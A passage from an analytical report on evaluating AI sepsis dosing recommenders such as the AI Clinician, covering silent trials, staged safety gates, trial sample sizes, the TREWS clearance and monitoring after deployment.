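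The software could also warn doctors when its advice is less reliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors, who assessed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgement of three other models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

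A sepsis recommender would need a different source for its traffic light, because three policies trained on the same hospital records could all learn the same mistake and give it a green light. A developer could instead show how many similar patients had received the recommended dose, which would have exposed the rarely used, aggressive dose that Ji and colleagues found. However, a dose can be rare because it is dangerous or because few doctors have tried it yet, so this warning would also discourage doctors from following the advice that most needs testing in a trial.

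## Running the system silently in intensive care, then showing its advice

In a simulation, researchers supply complete and correct patient data, but hospital records have gaps, delays and mistakes. The developer therefore connects the policy to live records and runs it silently (in "shadow mode") before doctors see any advice, while the treating team prescribes as usual. Researchers log whether the data arrived, how long the calculation took and how the suggested dose compared with the one given. Clinicians from outside the treating team can also rate the advice.

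Because nobody acts on the advice, silent evaluation puts patients at very little risk, but it cannot show how doctors would respond or whether patients would do better. It also has no agreed method. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a survey of silent trials that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

### What live records can reveal

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants will need surgery for a blocked kidney. On images held back from training, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a silent trial on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50 and labelled every kidney as blocked.

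The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where it scored 0.91.

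A sepsis policy could make a similar error with units. Suppose a pump delivers norepinephrine at 10 ml an hour to a patient who weighs 80 kg. The dose is 0.17 µg/kg/min if the syringe holds 4 mg in 50 ml, and 0.33 if it holds 8 mg. Software that assumes the weaker mixture when the syringe holds the stronger one would calculate half the true dose and could assign the patient to the wrong state.

Silent running can also expose a problem with how developers chose their training patients. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of excluding patients using information that becomes available only after the model has to make its prediction. The AI Clinician's developers did this when they excluded patients whose treatment had probably been withdrawn, because identifying those patients depended on knowing who died within the next 24 hours.

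Late entries can also leave the software working from outdated data. If a nurse raises an infusion rate at 11:40 but records the change at 12:10, a recommendation made at 12:00 uses the old dose. Researchers who later review the record will see the change at 11:40 and miss the problem. The software should therefore save an exact copy of the data it received for each recommendation.

Average completeness can be misleading because many time steps may lack at least one input even when each input is rarely missing. The AI Clinician's developers recorded 48 variables for each 4-hour step. If each were available 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 48 would be available only 38% of the time. Missing values tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be higher, but a developer should still count how many steps have every input. Filling a gap with an older reading is reasonable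 if the software also records how old the reading is.

Availability has the same problem, because a system that works 99% of the time is still down for about seven hours in a 30-day month. If those hours fall together, every patient in the unit could miss two consecutive recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a similar staged path for heart-rhythm drugs, also recommends counting how often patients fall outside what the model's data can support. For a sepsis policy, that count would include patients whose suggested dose is based on only a handful of past cases.

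### COMPOSER-LLM: a silent test of a prediction

Most silent trials test predictions, which are easier to evaluate than dose recommendations. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, ran one for COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis in emergency patients but does not recommend treatment. An older model, COMPOSER, scores each patient's risk every hour, and a score above 0.75 triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. The system then issues an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

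The system ran silently in two San Diego emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. One aim was to test whether it could handle notes that doctors had not finished.

| | Past records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.0087 | 0.0086 |

The silent trial covered 754 visits, and 139 of the patients had sepsis. The percentages imply that the system caught about 98 of them and raised about 71 false alarms.

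Its performance held up on live data, but the study's methods probably inflated the results. The researchers included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at least once, so the 70.8% excludes anyone with sepsis whom that older model had rated as low risk throughout. They also counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis ranked first.

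Two of the study's authors then reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. In a later post, *COMPOSER-LLM*, the team says this raises the share of useful alerts above 80%. To reach that figure, the team counted suspected bacterial infections as well as sepsis, a change it made after the results were in. The alert might also have added little if the patient's doctor already suspected an infection.

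Other sepsis models have had this problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then doctors already suspected sepsis. COMPOSER-LLM partly avoids this problem by making no predictions after a patient has received antibiotics.

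Investigators also have to check that a silent system's output does not reach clinicians. COMPOSER-LLM wrote its scores into the electronic record, and the hospital suppressed the alert that nurses would normally have seen. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* sets a stricter standard that keeps all output out of the medical record. A dosing trial should follow this standard, because a doctor who finds a suggested dose in the record may act on it.

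### Why nobody can mark a dose right or wrong afterwards

Researchers can check a prediction of sepsis by waiting to see whether doctors diagnose it, although the diagnosis may be imperfect. They can't check a dose recommendation this way when the doctor gives a different dose, because the record shows only what followed the dose given. For example, nobody can know whether the patient in Micocci and colleagues' interviews would have kept a safe blood pressure on the AI Clinician's lower vasopressor dose. When the doctor and the policy choose the same dose, the record does show the outcome, but the advice would not have changed the treatment.

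*AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters. For a dosing policy, this can test the model of the patient on which the advice depends. The AI Clinician's model gives the probability of each next state after any dose that doctors used often enough, including the dose a doctor has just given. If it predicts that 70% of a group of patients will have adequate blood pressure four hours after the doses they received, but only 50% do, the model is wrong about the effects of those doses, and the recommendations based on it are suspect.

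This check could have caught a fault that Ji and colleagues found, in which simulated vasopressors barely changed blood pressure. Passing the check would be weaker evidence than failing it, since a model can predict the effects of common doses well and still be wrong about the unusual doses it recommends. Researchers have to ask clinicians about those unusual doses.

### XP1: off-duty doctors rate the AI Clinician

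Imperial College London planned to take the AI Clinician through both stages. The registry entry for the silent study, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* (NCT05287477, known as XP1), describes software that processes patients' data from the electronic records of two London NHS trusts. The doctors caring for the patients do not see its output. Instead, the researchers show off-duty intensive care doctors batches of data in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers.

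Each of these evaluators first states the rates of fluid and vasopressor they would give. They then see the AI Clinician's doses, state their own again, and rate the suggested dose as "certainly too low", "possibly too low", "likely appropriate", "possibly too high" or "certainly too high". The researchers also planned to record how often essential and optional data were available, delays and technical faults, the doses patients received, and the patients' organ function and survival.

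Recording doses before and after the advice lets the researchers calculate the weight of advice, and the scale shows the direction of each disagreement. But a doctor may rate 150 ml of fluid an hour "certainly too high" for a patient without expecting it to cause harm. A safety gate therefore needs a separate question about harm, as in the panel reviews.

The team planned to report the median difference between the AI Clinician's doses and the evaluators', along with the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the differences). If the fluid doses differed by −400, −300, 0, 300 and 400 ml, the median would be zero even though four of the five pairs of doses were far apart. The interquartile range would show that spread, but neither figure would show one extreme dose in 50, so the report would also have to list the worst disagreements individually.

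The registry gives a start date of 24 March 2022 and a planned end date of 31 August 2024. According to Syfrah's copy, the last update was in October 2023, when Imperial's hospitals were recruiting and University College London Hospitals had not yet begun. The registry now lists the study's status as "unknown", which means the study has passed its planned end date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years.

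The target was 15 participants, and the entry does not make clear whether this includes the evaluators. Even if all 15 were patients and none received dangerous advice, the true share of patients receiving it could be as high as 18%. A study of this size can show whether the software works with a British hospital's records, but it can find only common dangers.

The registry entry also includes an estimate that the AI Clinician could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms. This is far smaller than the reduction of nearly two-thirds implied by the 2018 scores. XP1 was not designed to test either figure.

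### How silent results can mislead once doctors follow the advice

In silent running, the policy makes recommendations for patients whose doctors chose all the earlier doses. Once doctors start to follow the advice, the policy will make recommendations for patients whose condition its earlier advice has affected.

Suppose a policy always suggests a vasopressor dose 0.05 µg/kg/min above the patient's current one. During silent running, the doctor keeps a patient on 0.10 all day, and the policy suggests 0.15 six times. An outside evaluator sees six small disagreements and may call each of them defensible. If the doctor followed the advice each time, the dose would rise to 0.15, then 0.20, and reach 0.40 by the end of the day, but the silent trial would not show this escalation.

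Real policies are less crude, but earlier treatment can strongly influence them. In the policy that Gross examined, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in over 90% of states. Silent data also include few patients whose treatment matched the policy for a whole day. If doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time, independently at each step, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of patients will have received its doses for six steps in a row. Researchers can look for runaway doses by feeding a policy's suggestions back into a patient model, as Ji and colleagues did, although the result depends on the model's accuracy.

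Displaying the output can distort the evaluation of a prediction as well. The COMPOSER-LLM study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered blood cultures and gave at least four days of antibiotics. Suppose nurses had seen the roughly 169 alerts, and early treatment had prevented organ failure in 20 of the 98 patients who would otherwise have developed sepsis. Those 20 alerts would count as false, and the share of correct alerts would fall from 58% to 46% because the system had helped. Now suppose the alerts had instead prompted doctors to order those cultures and antibiotics for 15 more patients whose organ dysfunction had another cause. Those patients would meet the definition of sepsis, and the share would rise to 67% although the predictions were no better.

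Staff may also change what they record. Doctors might order more lactate tests because the software needs them, or postpone a decision until the next recommendation is due. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurements from the silent phase after the display is switched on, and explain any change.

### XP2: the advice moves to the bedside

The second study, registered as Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (NCT05748301), was designed to test whether the AI Clinician could feasibly run in real time on dedicated bedside computers, before a large randomised trial. It was planned for four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust and one at University College London Hospitals. Only senior registrars, fellows and consultants would use the system, and studies of nurses would follow.

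Each time a doctor used it, the software would ask three things:

- Is the suggested dose appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you change your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if the dose were about to be given automatically?

The question about changing the prescription reflects the main difference from XP1, which is that the advice in XP2 could affect a patient's treatment. The question about automatic delivery matches the one in the Imperial simulation. However, nobody knows in advance which doses in XP2 are unsafe, so the answers could not be used to calculate a catch rate.

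The researchers also planned to count the patients identified each week and the number of times the system was used for each patient. They would record organ function every hour for up to 48 hours after each decision. Users would report faults on a form kept separate from the AI Clinician, so that they could still report a fault if the server failed. Two clinicians would give interviews at the end.

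Patients had to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and eligible for full treatment. XP1 had instead required a stay of more than 24 hours, which would have been awkward for a system meant to advise early, because nobody can know on a patient's arrival whether they will stay that long.

The design fits the early studies covered by DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline described by the IDEAL Collaboration. These studies examine how an AI system performs and how safe it appears when people first use it in a small clinical setting, before wider use. XP2 had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the advice improved outcomes. It also excluded junior doctors, who in the simulation wanted a second opinion far more often than seniors did.

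Its target was 64 participants, doctors and patients combined. Syfrah (2023) lists a start date of 28 February 2023 and a planned end date of 30 June 2023. The entry shows no updates since it was posted, and the status is again "unknown".

XP2's entry describes XP1 in the past tense, as having tested the system's safety, although XP1's own entry still listed the study as recruiting eight months later. The silent work may have finished early at one site, or the team may have written the description before the work was finished. No results from either study appear to have been published by early October 2026. This does not show that the studies failed or that the AI Clinician is unsafe, because researchers often publish late and leave registry entries out of date, and either study may have stopped for reasons such as funding or staffing. But a hospital that wanted to use the system could not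 count either study as evidence.

### A staged plan with illustrative gates

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, by the team that developed the ventilator assistant AVA, notes that some sign of effectiveness may be needed to justify deploying and testing a system, but early research rarely provides one. One solution is to require evidence of safety before clinicians see the system's advice, and to test for benefit in the trial. The following plan does this for a sepsis policy, using numbers invented for illustration.

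| Stage | Condition for moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, technical checks only | For eight weeks, all essential inputs are present and up to date for 95% of recommendations, and 99% of recommendations are ready within five minutes. Staff find no errors in units or drug names in the last four weeks. | The hospital's clinical safety lead and head of intensive care |
| Silent running with outside evaluators | Evaluators rate one recommendation for each of 300 patients, and none is dangerous. The policy also meets a separate limit for each known hazard. | A clinical panel independent of the developer |
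| Display to senior doctors in one unit | Evaluators find no more than one dangerous recommendation in the first 100, and no patient comes to serious harm from following the advice. | An independent safety committee |
| Display in four units, including at night | The same limits hold in every unit, and a second-opinion doctor is always available. | The safety committee, followed by the trial's ethics committee |

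The system would have to give no dangerous advice in 300 patients to rule out a rate above about 1%, by the calculation used for expert panels. If each of four units had two eligible patients a week, reaching 300 would take about nine months. The four months planned for XP2 would have yielded about 140 patients.

The 300 ordinary patients may include very few in the rarer hazard scenarios, so the software also checks all its silent recommendations against the hazard definitions, and evaluators review any that match.

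#### Why overrides make a poor gate

The plan sets no limit on overrides, the occasions when a doctor rejects the advice. Suppose a share *u* of recommendations is unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation, stopping 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. The override rate is then:

0.83*u* + 0.29(1 − *u*)

Doctors override 30% of the advice if 1.9% of it is unsafe, and 34% if 10% is unsafe. With only 64 responses, chance could move the observed rate by about 11 points in either direction, so a fivefold increase in unsafe advice could easily go unnoticed.

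Doctors' reasons for overriding the system are more useful than the override rate. If several doctors reject fluid for patients on kidney replacement therapy, the system may be giving advice on patients it was meant to exclude. A falling override rate also needs investigation, because doctors may have learned when the advice is good or may have stopped checking it. To find out which, researchers would have to bring the same doctors back to a simulator and plant unsafe advice there, since they cannot do so at a real bedside.

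#### When to stop

The safety committee needs stopping rules before the display goes live. In this plan, the hospital switches off the display at once if a patient comes to serious harm after a doctor follows the advice, if the software shows one patient's dose for another patient, or if evaluators find a second dangerous recommendation among the first 100.

The last of these rules would stop a policy with a true danger rate of 5% about 96% of the time, one with a rate of 2% about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 9% of the time. Because the rule is much less likely to stop a moderately bad policy than a very bad one, the plan requires 300 silent cases first. The calculation assumes that recommendations are independent, so the 100 recommendations should come from as many patients as possible.

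Any doctor or nurse in the unit should be able to stop the system, but only the safety committee can restart it. Someone also has to read the incoming reports every day. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies repeatedly called for clear ownership, channels for feedback and rules for retiring a model, but offered little direct evidence of how hospitals handle these in practice.

Evaluators may also notice a danger unrelated to the software, such as a current patient's untreated low blood pressure. If they see data in real time, the protocol should specify how they can alert the unit, even though the evaluation would then no longer be silent for that patient. The pseudonymised batches in XP1 would have made such an alert difficult.

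#### Rolling back

After staff switch off the screen in a rollback, some patients will still be on doses that the software suggested. Staff need a list of those patients and a doctor to reassess each one. Returning everyone to their earlier dose at once could cause a dangerously sudden change in vasopressor, and doctors can only watch for overload in patients who have already had extra fluid.

The hospital can rehearse this during silent running, when a mistake affects nobody. Staff switch the software off without warning, check that every displayed dose disappears from the test screens, and time how long the list takes to produce. They should also practise returning to an earlier version, in case an update causes a fault.

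After a rollback, the software can keep running silently while the team looks for the fault. If the developer corrects only a display error, repeating the technical checks may be enough. A retrained policy is a different policy and has to pass the silent stages again on new patients, as the Toronto team's kidney model did.

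## Controlled trials and monitoring after introduction

A controlled trial tests whether patients do better because of a policy, which a period of bedside use without obvious trouble cannot show. The trial compares patients whose doctors can see the policy's advice with similar patients whose doctors cannot, so it measures the combined effect of the policy, the screen that presents the advice and the clinicians who accept, change or ignore it. Zhao calls this combination a joint human–AI policy.

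A trial result applies to the version of the system and the group of users that the researchers studied. If a hospital later moves the recommendations from a side panel to a pop-up, or opens the system to junior doctors, patients are being treated in a way that the trial didn't test.

### Randomising patients, units or single decisions

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
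| Patients | Doctors see the advice for a random half of the eligible patients | Needs the fewest patients | The same doctors treat both groups |
| Units | Some intensive care units get the display and others do not | Staff rarely treat both groups | Needs many units |
| Stepped rollout | All units start without the display and switch it on at random dates | Staff can be trained one unit at a time | Other changes over time can look like an effect |
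| Single decisions | The software shows or hides its advice at random each time | Each patient provides many comparisons | Works only for short-term effects |

Randomising patients risks contamination, in which the comparison group receives some of the intervention. A doctor who has seen the software recommend less fluid for ten patients may start giving less fluid to everyone. The two groups then receive similar care, and the trial underestimates the effect.

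Randomising whole units reduces this risk, but patients in the same unit share staff, equipment and habits, so each patient adds less information than an independent one would. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same unit. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

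In a stepped rollout, most of the patients treated with the display arrive later than those treated without it. If units start using the display at an even pace over two years, the average gap is eight months. If mortality were falling by 1.5 percentage points a year for other reasons, the software would appear in a simple comparison to save one patient in 100, even if it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for the trend, but the result then depends on how well they model it.

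Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials, which randomise single decisions, for systems that send patients frequent prompts, such as suggestions to take a walk. In sepsis, this design could test whether showing clinicians a recommended vasopressor dose improves blood pressure an hour later. It could not measure the effect on survival, because every patient would receive some care with the system's advice and some without, and fluid given at one step would still be in the body at the next.

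### How many patients a mortality trial needs

Assume that 30% of patients die under usual care and that the advice, if doctors always followed it, would reduce this to 27%. That is the 10% relative reduction estimated in the registry entry for XP1. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

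where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two mortality rates. With 0.30 and 0.27, this gives about 3,550 in each group, or 7,100 in all. Four units with two eligible patients a week each, the rate assumed in the staged plan above, would take 17 years to enrol them.

Doctors will not always follow the advice. If they follow it for half of the patients, and those patients benefit as much as anyone else would, mortality falls only to 28.5%. Halving the difference in mortality roughly quadruples the number of patients the trial needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference.

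| Patients whose doctors follow the advice | Mortality with the display | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.0% | 7,100 |
| 75% | 27.75% | 12,700 |
| 50% | 28.5% | 28,900 |
| 25% | 29.25% | 116,400 |

Contamination further increases the required sample size. If doctors follow the advice for half of the display group, and carry-over leads a tenth of the comparison group to receive the same treatment, the total rises from 28,900 to about 45,000.

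The table's assumption of equal benefit could be wrong in either direction. Doctors might accept advice mainly when it is close to what they would have done anyway, which would shrink the effect further. Or they might reject mainly the bad advice, in which case their patients could do better than if the doctors followed every recommendation.

Excluding patients whose doctors ignored the advice would undo the randomisation, because doctors may ignore it more often in the sickest patients. The main analysis therefore has to compare everyone in the display group with everyone in the comparison group. Researchers can recover some statistical power by running the software silently for the comparison group and planning a separate analysis of the patients in both groups whose first recommendation differed from usual care. This analysis should use only the first recommendation, since the display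 may have influenced the patient's condition by the time of the next one.

### Safety outcomes and stopping rules

Measuring only mortality would miss some harms and detect others too late. A sepsis trial should also count abnormal heart rhythms, tissue damage from poor blood supply, episodes of very low blood pressure, and patients who need a ventilator or kidney replacement therapy after receiving extra fluid. Following patients for 90 days would allow time for delayed harm from fluid to appear.

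An independent committee examines the results at intervals and can end the trial early. If it tested for a difference at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, a system with no effect would have about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result at least once. Committees therefore use stricter thresholds for early analyses, and they often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

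For example, a committee could stop the trial for harm if the difference in mortality reached two standard errors, and for benefit if it reached three. With 1,000 patients in each group and mortality around 30%, the trial would end if mortality were about 4 percentage points higher with the display, or about 6 points lower. The committee would also review each serious event individually, because a single death after a tenfold dosing error is enough reason to switch the system off.

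### An insulin recommender tested in 16 patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a recommender to suggest insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained and tested it on the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, then evaluated it in a small prospective trial.

The system consists of a patient model, which predicts blood glucose at seven points in the day, and a policy, which tries out doses on this model to plan a day ahead. The reward falls as glucose moves away from a healthy level and is lowest, at −1, when glucose drops to dangerous levels, below 70 mg/dl (3.9 mmol/L). Training also penalised the policy for departing from the doses clinicians had given, to keep its advice within ordinary practice.

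The patient model's predictions were wrong by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on test patients from the same data and 2.3 mmol/L on patients from elsewhere. This is a large error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, because a patient with a predicted glucose of 6.0 could easily be at the bottom of that range, on the edge of dangerously low glucose. The team then tested the recommendations in four stages.

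| Stage | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with doctors | 40 past patients, 226 insulin doses | Average distance from an expert panel's dose was 1.18 units for the software, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors |
| Blinded review at another hospital | 40 past cases | The panel preferred the software's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later |
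| Review at the bedside | 40 plans for 20 current patients | Doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans at the second review |
| Single-group trial | 16 patients, up to 5 days each | Doctors adopted 90.2% of recommendations, and mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The three specialists on the first-stage panel came from Zhongshan Hospital, which had supplied some of the training records. The policy had learned partly by imitating that hospital's doctors, so its closeness to the panel may reflect a shared local style. The comparison at the other hospital is more convincing because the panel there did not know which plan was the software's, but it measured expert preference rather than patients' health.

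In the bedside stage, adoption rose between the two reviews. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but the doctors may have started checking the advice less.

In the trial, the share of time patients spent in the target range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24. Time below the range barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no patient had severe low blood glucose. But the trial had no comparison group, and these patients had been admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals and their doctors adjusted the insulin twice a day, so most would probably have improved without the software.

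The trial gives no sign that the software's advice beat ordinary care. To decide how many patients to enrol, the researchers assumed that glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L after clinicians optimised the insulin in the usual way. With the software, it also fell by 2.5 mmol/L. The trial does suggest that doctors can use the system without obvious harm. Sixteen patients had no severe events, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

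None of this testing took place in intensive care, and the study excluded people with acute complications of diabetes or planned surgery. Patients in septic shock can deteriorate within minutes. Insulin dosing also provides much better feedback than sepsis treatment, because staff measured glucose seven times a day and could see within hours whether it had reached the target. The sequence of tests is a useful model for sepsis, but the results provide very little evidence about treating it.

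### Trials in intensive care

No controlled trial of a reinforcement-learning treatment recommender in intensive care appears to have been published by early October 2026. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) noted that the AI Clinician's findings still needed validation in prospective studies that change treatment. Newer systems have also relied on retrospective data. For example, EZ-Vent, which recommends ventilator settings, learned from more than 26,000 past cases, and its developers judged it by off-policy evaluation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*.

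Researchers can test reinforcement-learning systems in large randomised trials. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) did so with an exercise assistant in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. Poor exercise advice is seldom dangerous, though, so researchers can enrol many people without first doing months of safety work.

Randomised trials in intensive care have tested other kinds of decision support. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviews ten such trials, with about 100,000 adult patients in total, found in a literature search up to November 2025. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised support. In eight trials, the decision support improved at least one process measure, such as earlier recognition of deterioration or better adherence to a protocol. Only two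 trials reported lower mortality, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with a machine-learning early-warning system.

Both of those systems identify patients at risk and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. Their results show that software can help intensive care staff, but they are not evidence for a policy that recommends unusual doses. A sepsis recommender could also improve "adherence" without improving patient outcomes, because doctors might follow it more often even if its doses were poor.

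An improvement in a process measure can be too small to visibly affect survival, even when the measure is clearly linked to good care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of emergency patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. If faster antibiotics saved one in 20 of the extra patients who received them, mortality would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points.

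### A kidney alert with signs of harm

An alert can change treatment even if it doesn't recommend a dose. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 hospital patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. For about half of them, a message told the clinician about the injury and offered a set of relevant tests to order. Within 14 days, the main outcome (worsening of the injury, dialysis or death) occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

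Results differed between hospitals, which the average did not show. Wilson and colleagues ran the trial in four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it, Physician's Weekly reported. These hospitals had 765 of the patients, so if the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 60 patients died with the alert and 33 without it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

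The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. But examining six hospitals gives several chances to find an extreme result, and nobody has established what caused this one. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluid more often in the alert group, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and too much fluid can harm a patient whose kidneys cannot remove it. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson raised excess fluid and distraction as possible causes but said there was no "one clear culprit".

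A sepsis recommender would directly influence fluid treatment, and it would probably come from a large teaching hospital with many specialists. Its trial should therefore include smaller hospitals from the start. Each should have its own safety limit, because a stopping rule based on the overall average would not have stopped the kidney trial.

Non-randomised studies of kidney alerts had more favourable results than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with lower mortality.

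### TREWS: a cleared alert without a randomised outcome study

TREWS, the sepsis alert whose users Henry and colleagues interviewed, has been far more successful. Its best-known outcome study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that confounding remains possible because the study did not randomise clinicians' responses.

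The study compared prompt with late responses to the same alert, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. Staff who respond promptly may differ from those who don't, or may be having a quieter day. For example, half of the patients might arrive on quiet shifts, when mortality is 13% and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time, and half on busy shifts, when mortality is 20% and staff confirm 40% in time. Even if the alert made no difference, mortality would be about 15% among patients whose alerts were confirmed in time and 18% among the rest.

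| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Mortality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 80 patients, 13% die | 40 patients, 20% die | 15.3% |
| Late response | 20 patients, 13% die | 60 patients, 20% die | 18.3% |

Prompt responses appear to save about 3 lives in every 100, close to the published figure. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not help, because the difference in this example comes from the staff. The real association may still be partly or wholly causal, since early treatment of sepsis plausibly saves lives. But Scientific American's headline, *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, presents the effect as proven. In the same article, Mark Sendak, who works on a competing system at Duke University, called for more studies, ideally trials with outside partners who have no stake in the results.

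The researchers' figures on use are less open to this objection. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system using the Epic Sepsis Model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. By the sample-size calculation above, an alert that influenced only 13% of patients would need a trial about 59 times as large as one that influenced them all.

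In May 2026, the FDA gave TREWS 510(k) clearance. Its maker, Bayesian Health (2026), says TREWS is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this clearance. The 510(k) route generally requires a device to be as safe and effective as one already on the market, and it does not require a randomised trial showing that fewer patients die. Medical Device Network reports that the clearance relied on the prospective study and that the system's sensitivity is 82%. Hospitals can now seek extra payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme, for using TREWS (epocrates, *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can*, 2026).

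This is a weak precedent for a dosing policy, because doctors cannot check an unusual dose at the bedside the way they can check a sepsis alert. Payment may also speed up adoption, and a randomised trial becomes harder to run once few hospitals are willing to go without the system. Developers of a dosing policy should therefore run the trial before the product goes on general sale.

### DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI

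Two reporting standards set out what researchers should disclose. For early studies like XP2, the standard is DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist agreed by 151 experts from 18 countries (Vasey, 2022). According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the panel considered an item on users' trust but left it out because researchers have no accepted way to measure trust.

CONSORT-AI extends the general standard for reporting randomised trials by asking researchers to state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor or missing data, how people interacted with the output, and what errors they found. Without the version, a hospital cannot know whether it is buying the policy that passed the trial. Munoz and colleagues found that trials in intensive care often reported such details incompletely.

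Neither standard sets a pass mark. Wang and colleagues supplied a completed CONSORT-AI checklist with their insulin trial, which makes the study easier to assess but does not make up for the missing comparison group.

### What to monitor once the system is in use

A trial ends after a fixed period, but patients, staff and treatments keep changing. Zhao says a hospital should track the distribution of recommended actions, outcomes overall and by group, the system's uncertainty, overrides and the quality of the data.

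The hospital can detect problems earliest by tracking the policy's recommendations, because it can count them without waiting for patient outcomes. If the policy recommended a vasopressor in 30% of cases during the trial and now does so in 45%, the patients may be sicker, a new pump may be reporting doses in different units, or doctors' use of earlier recommendations may have put patients in states where the policy recommends vasopressors more often. The team can separate these explanations by comparing current patients' blood pressure and severity of illness with those of the trial patients, then checking a sample of records by hand.

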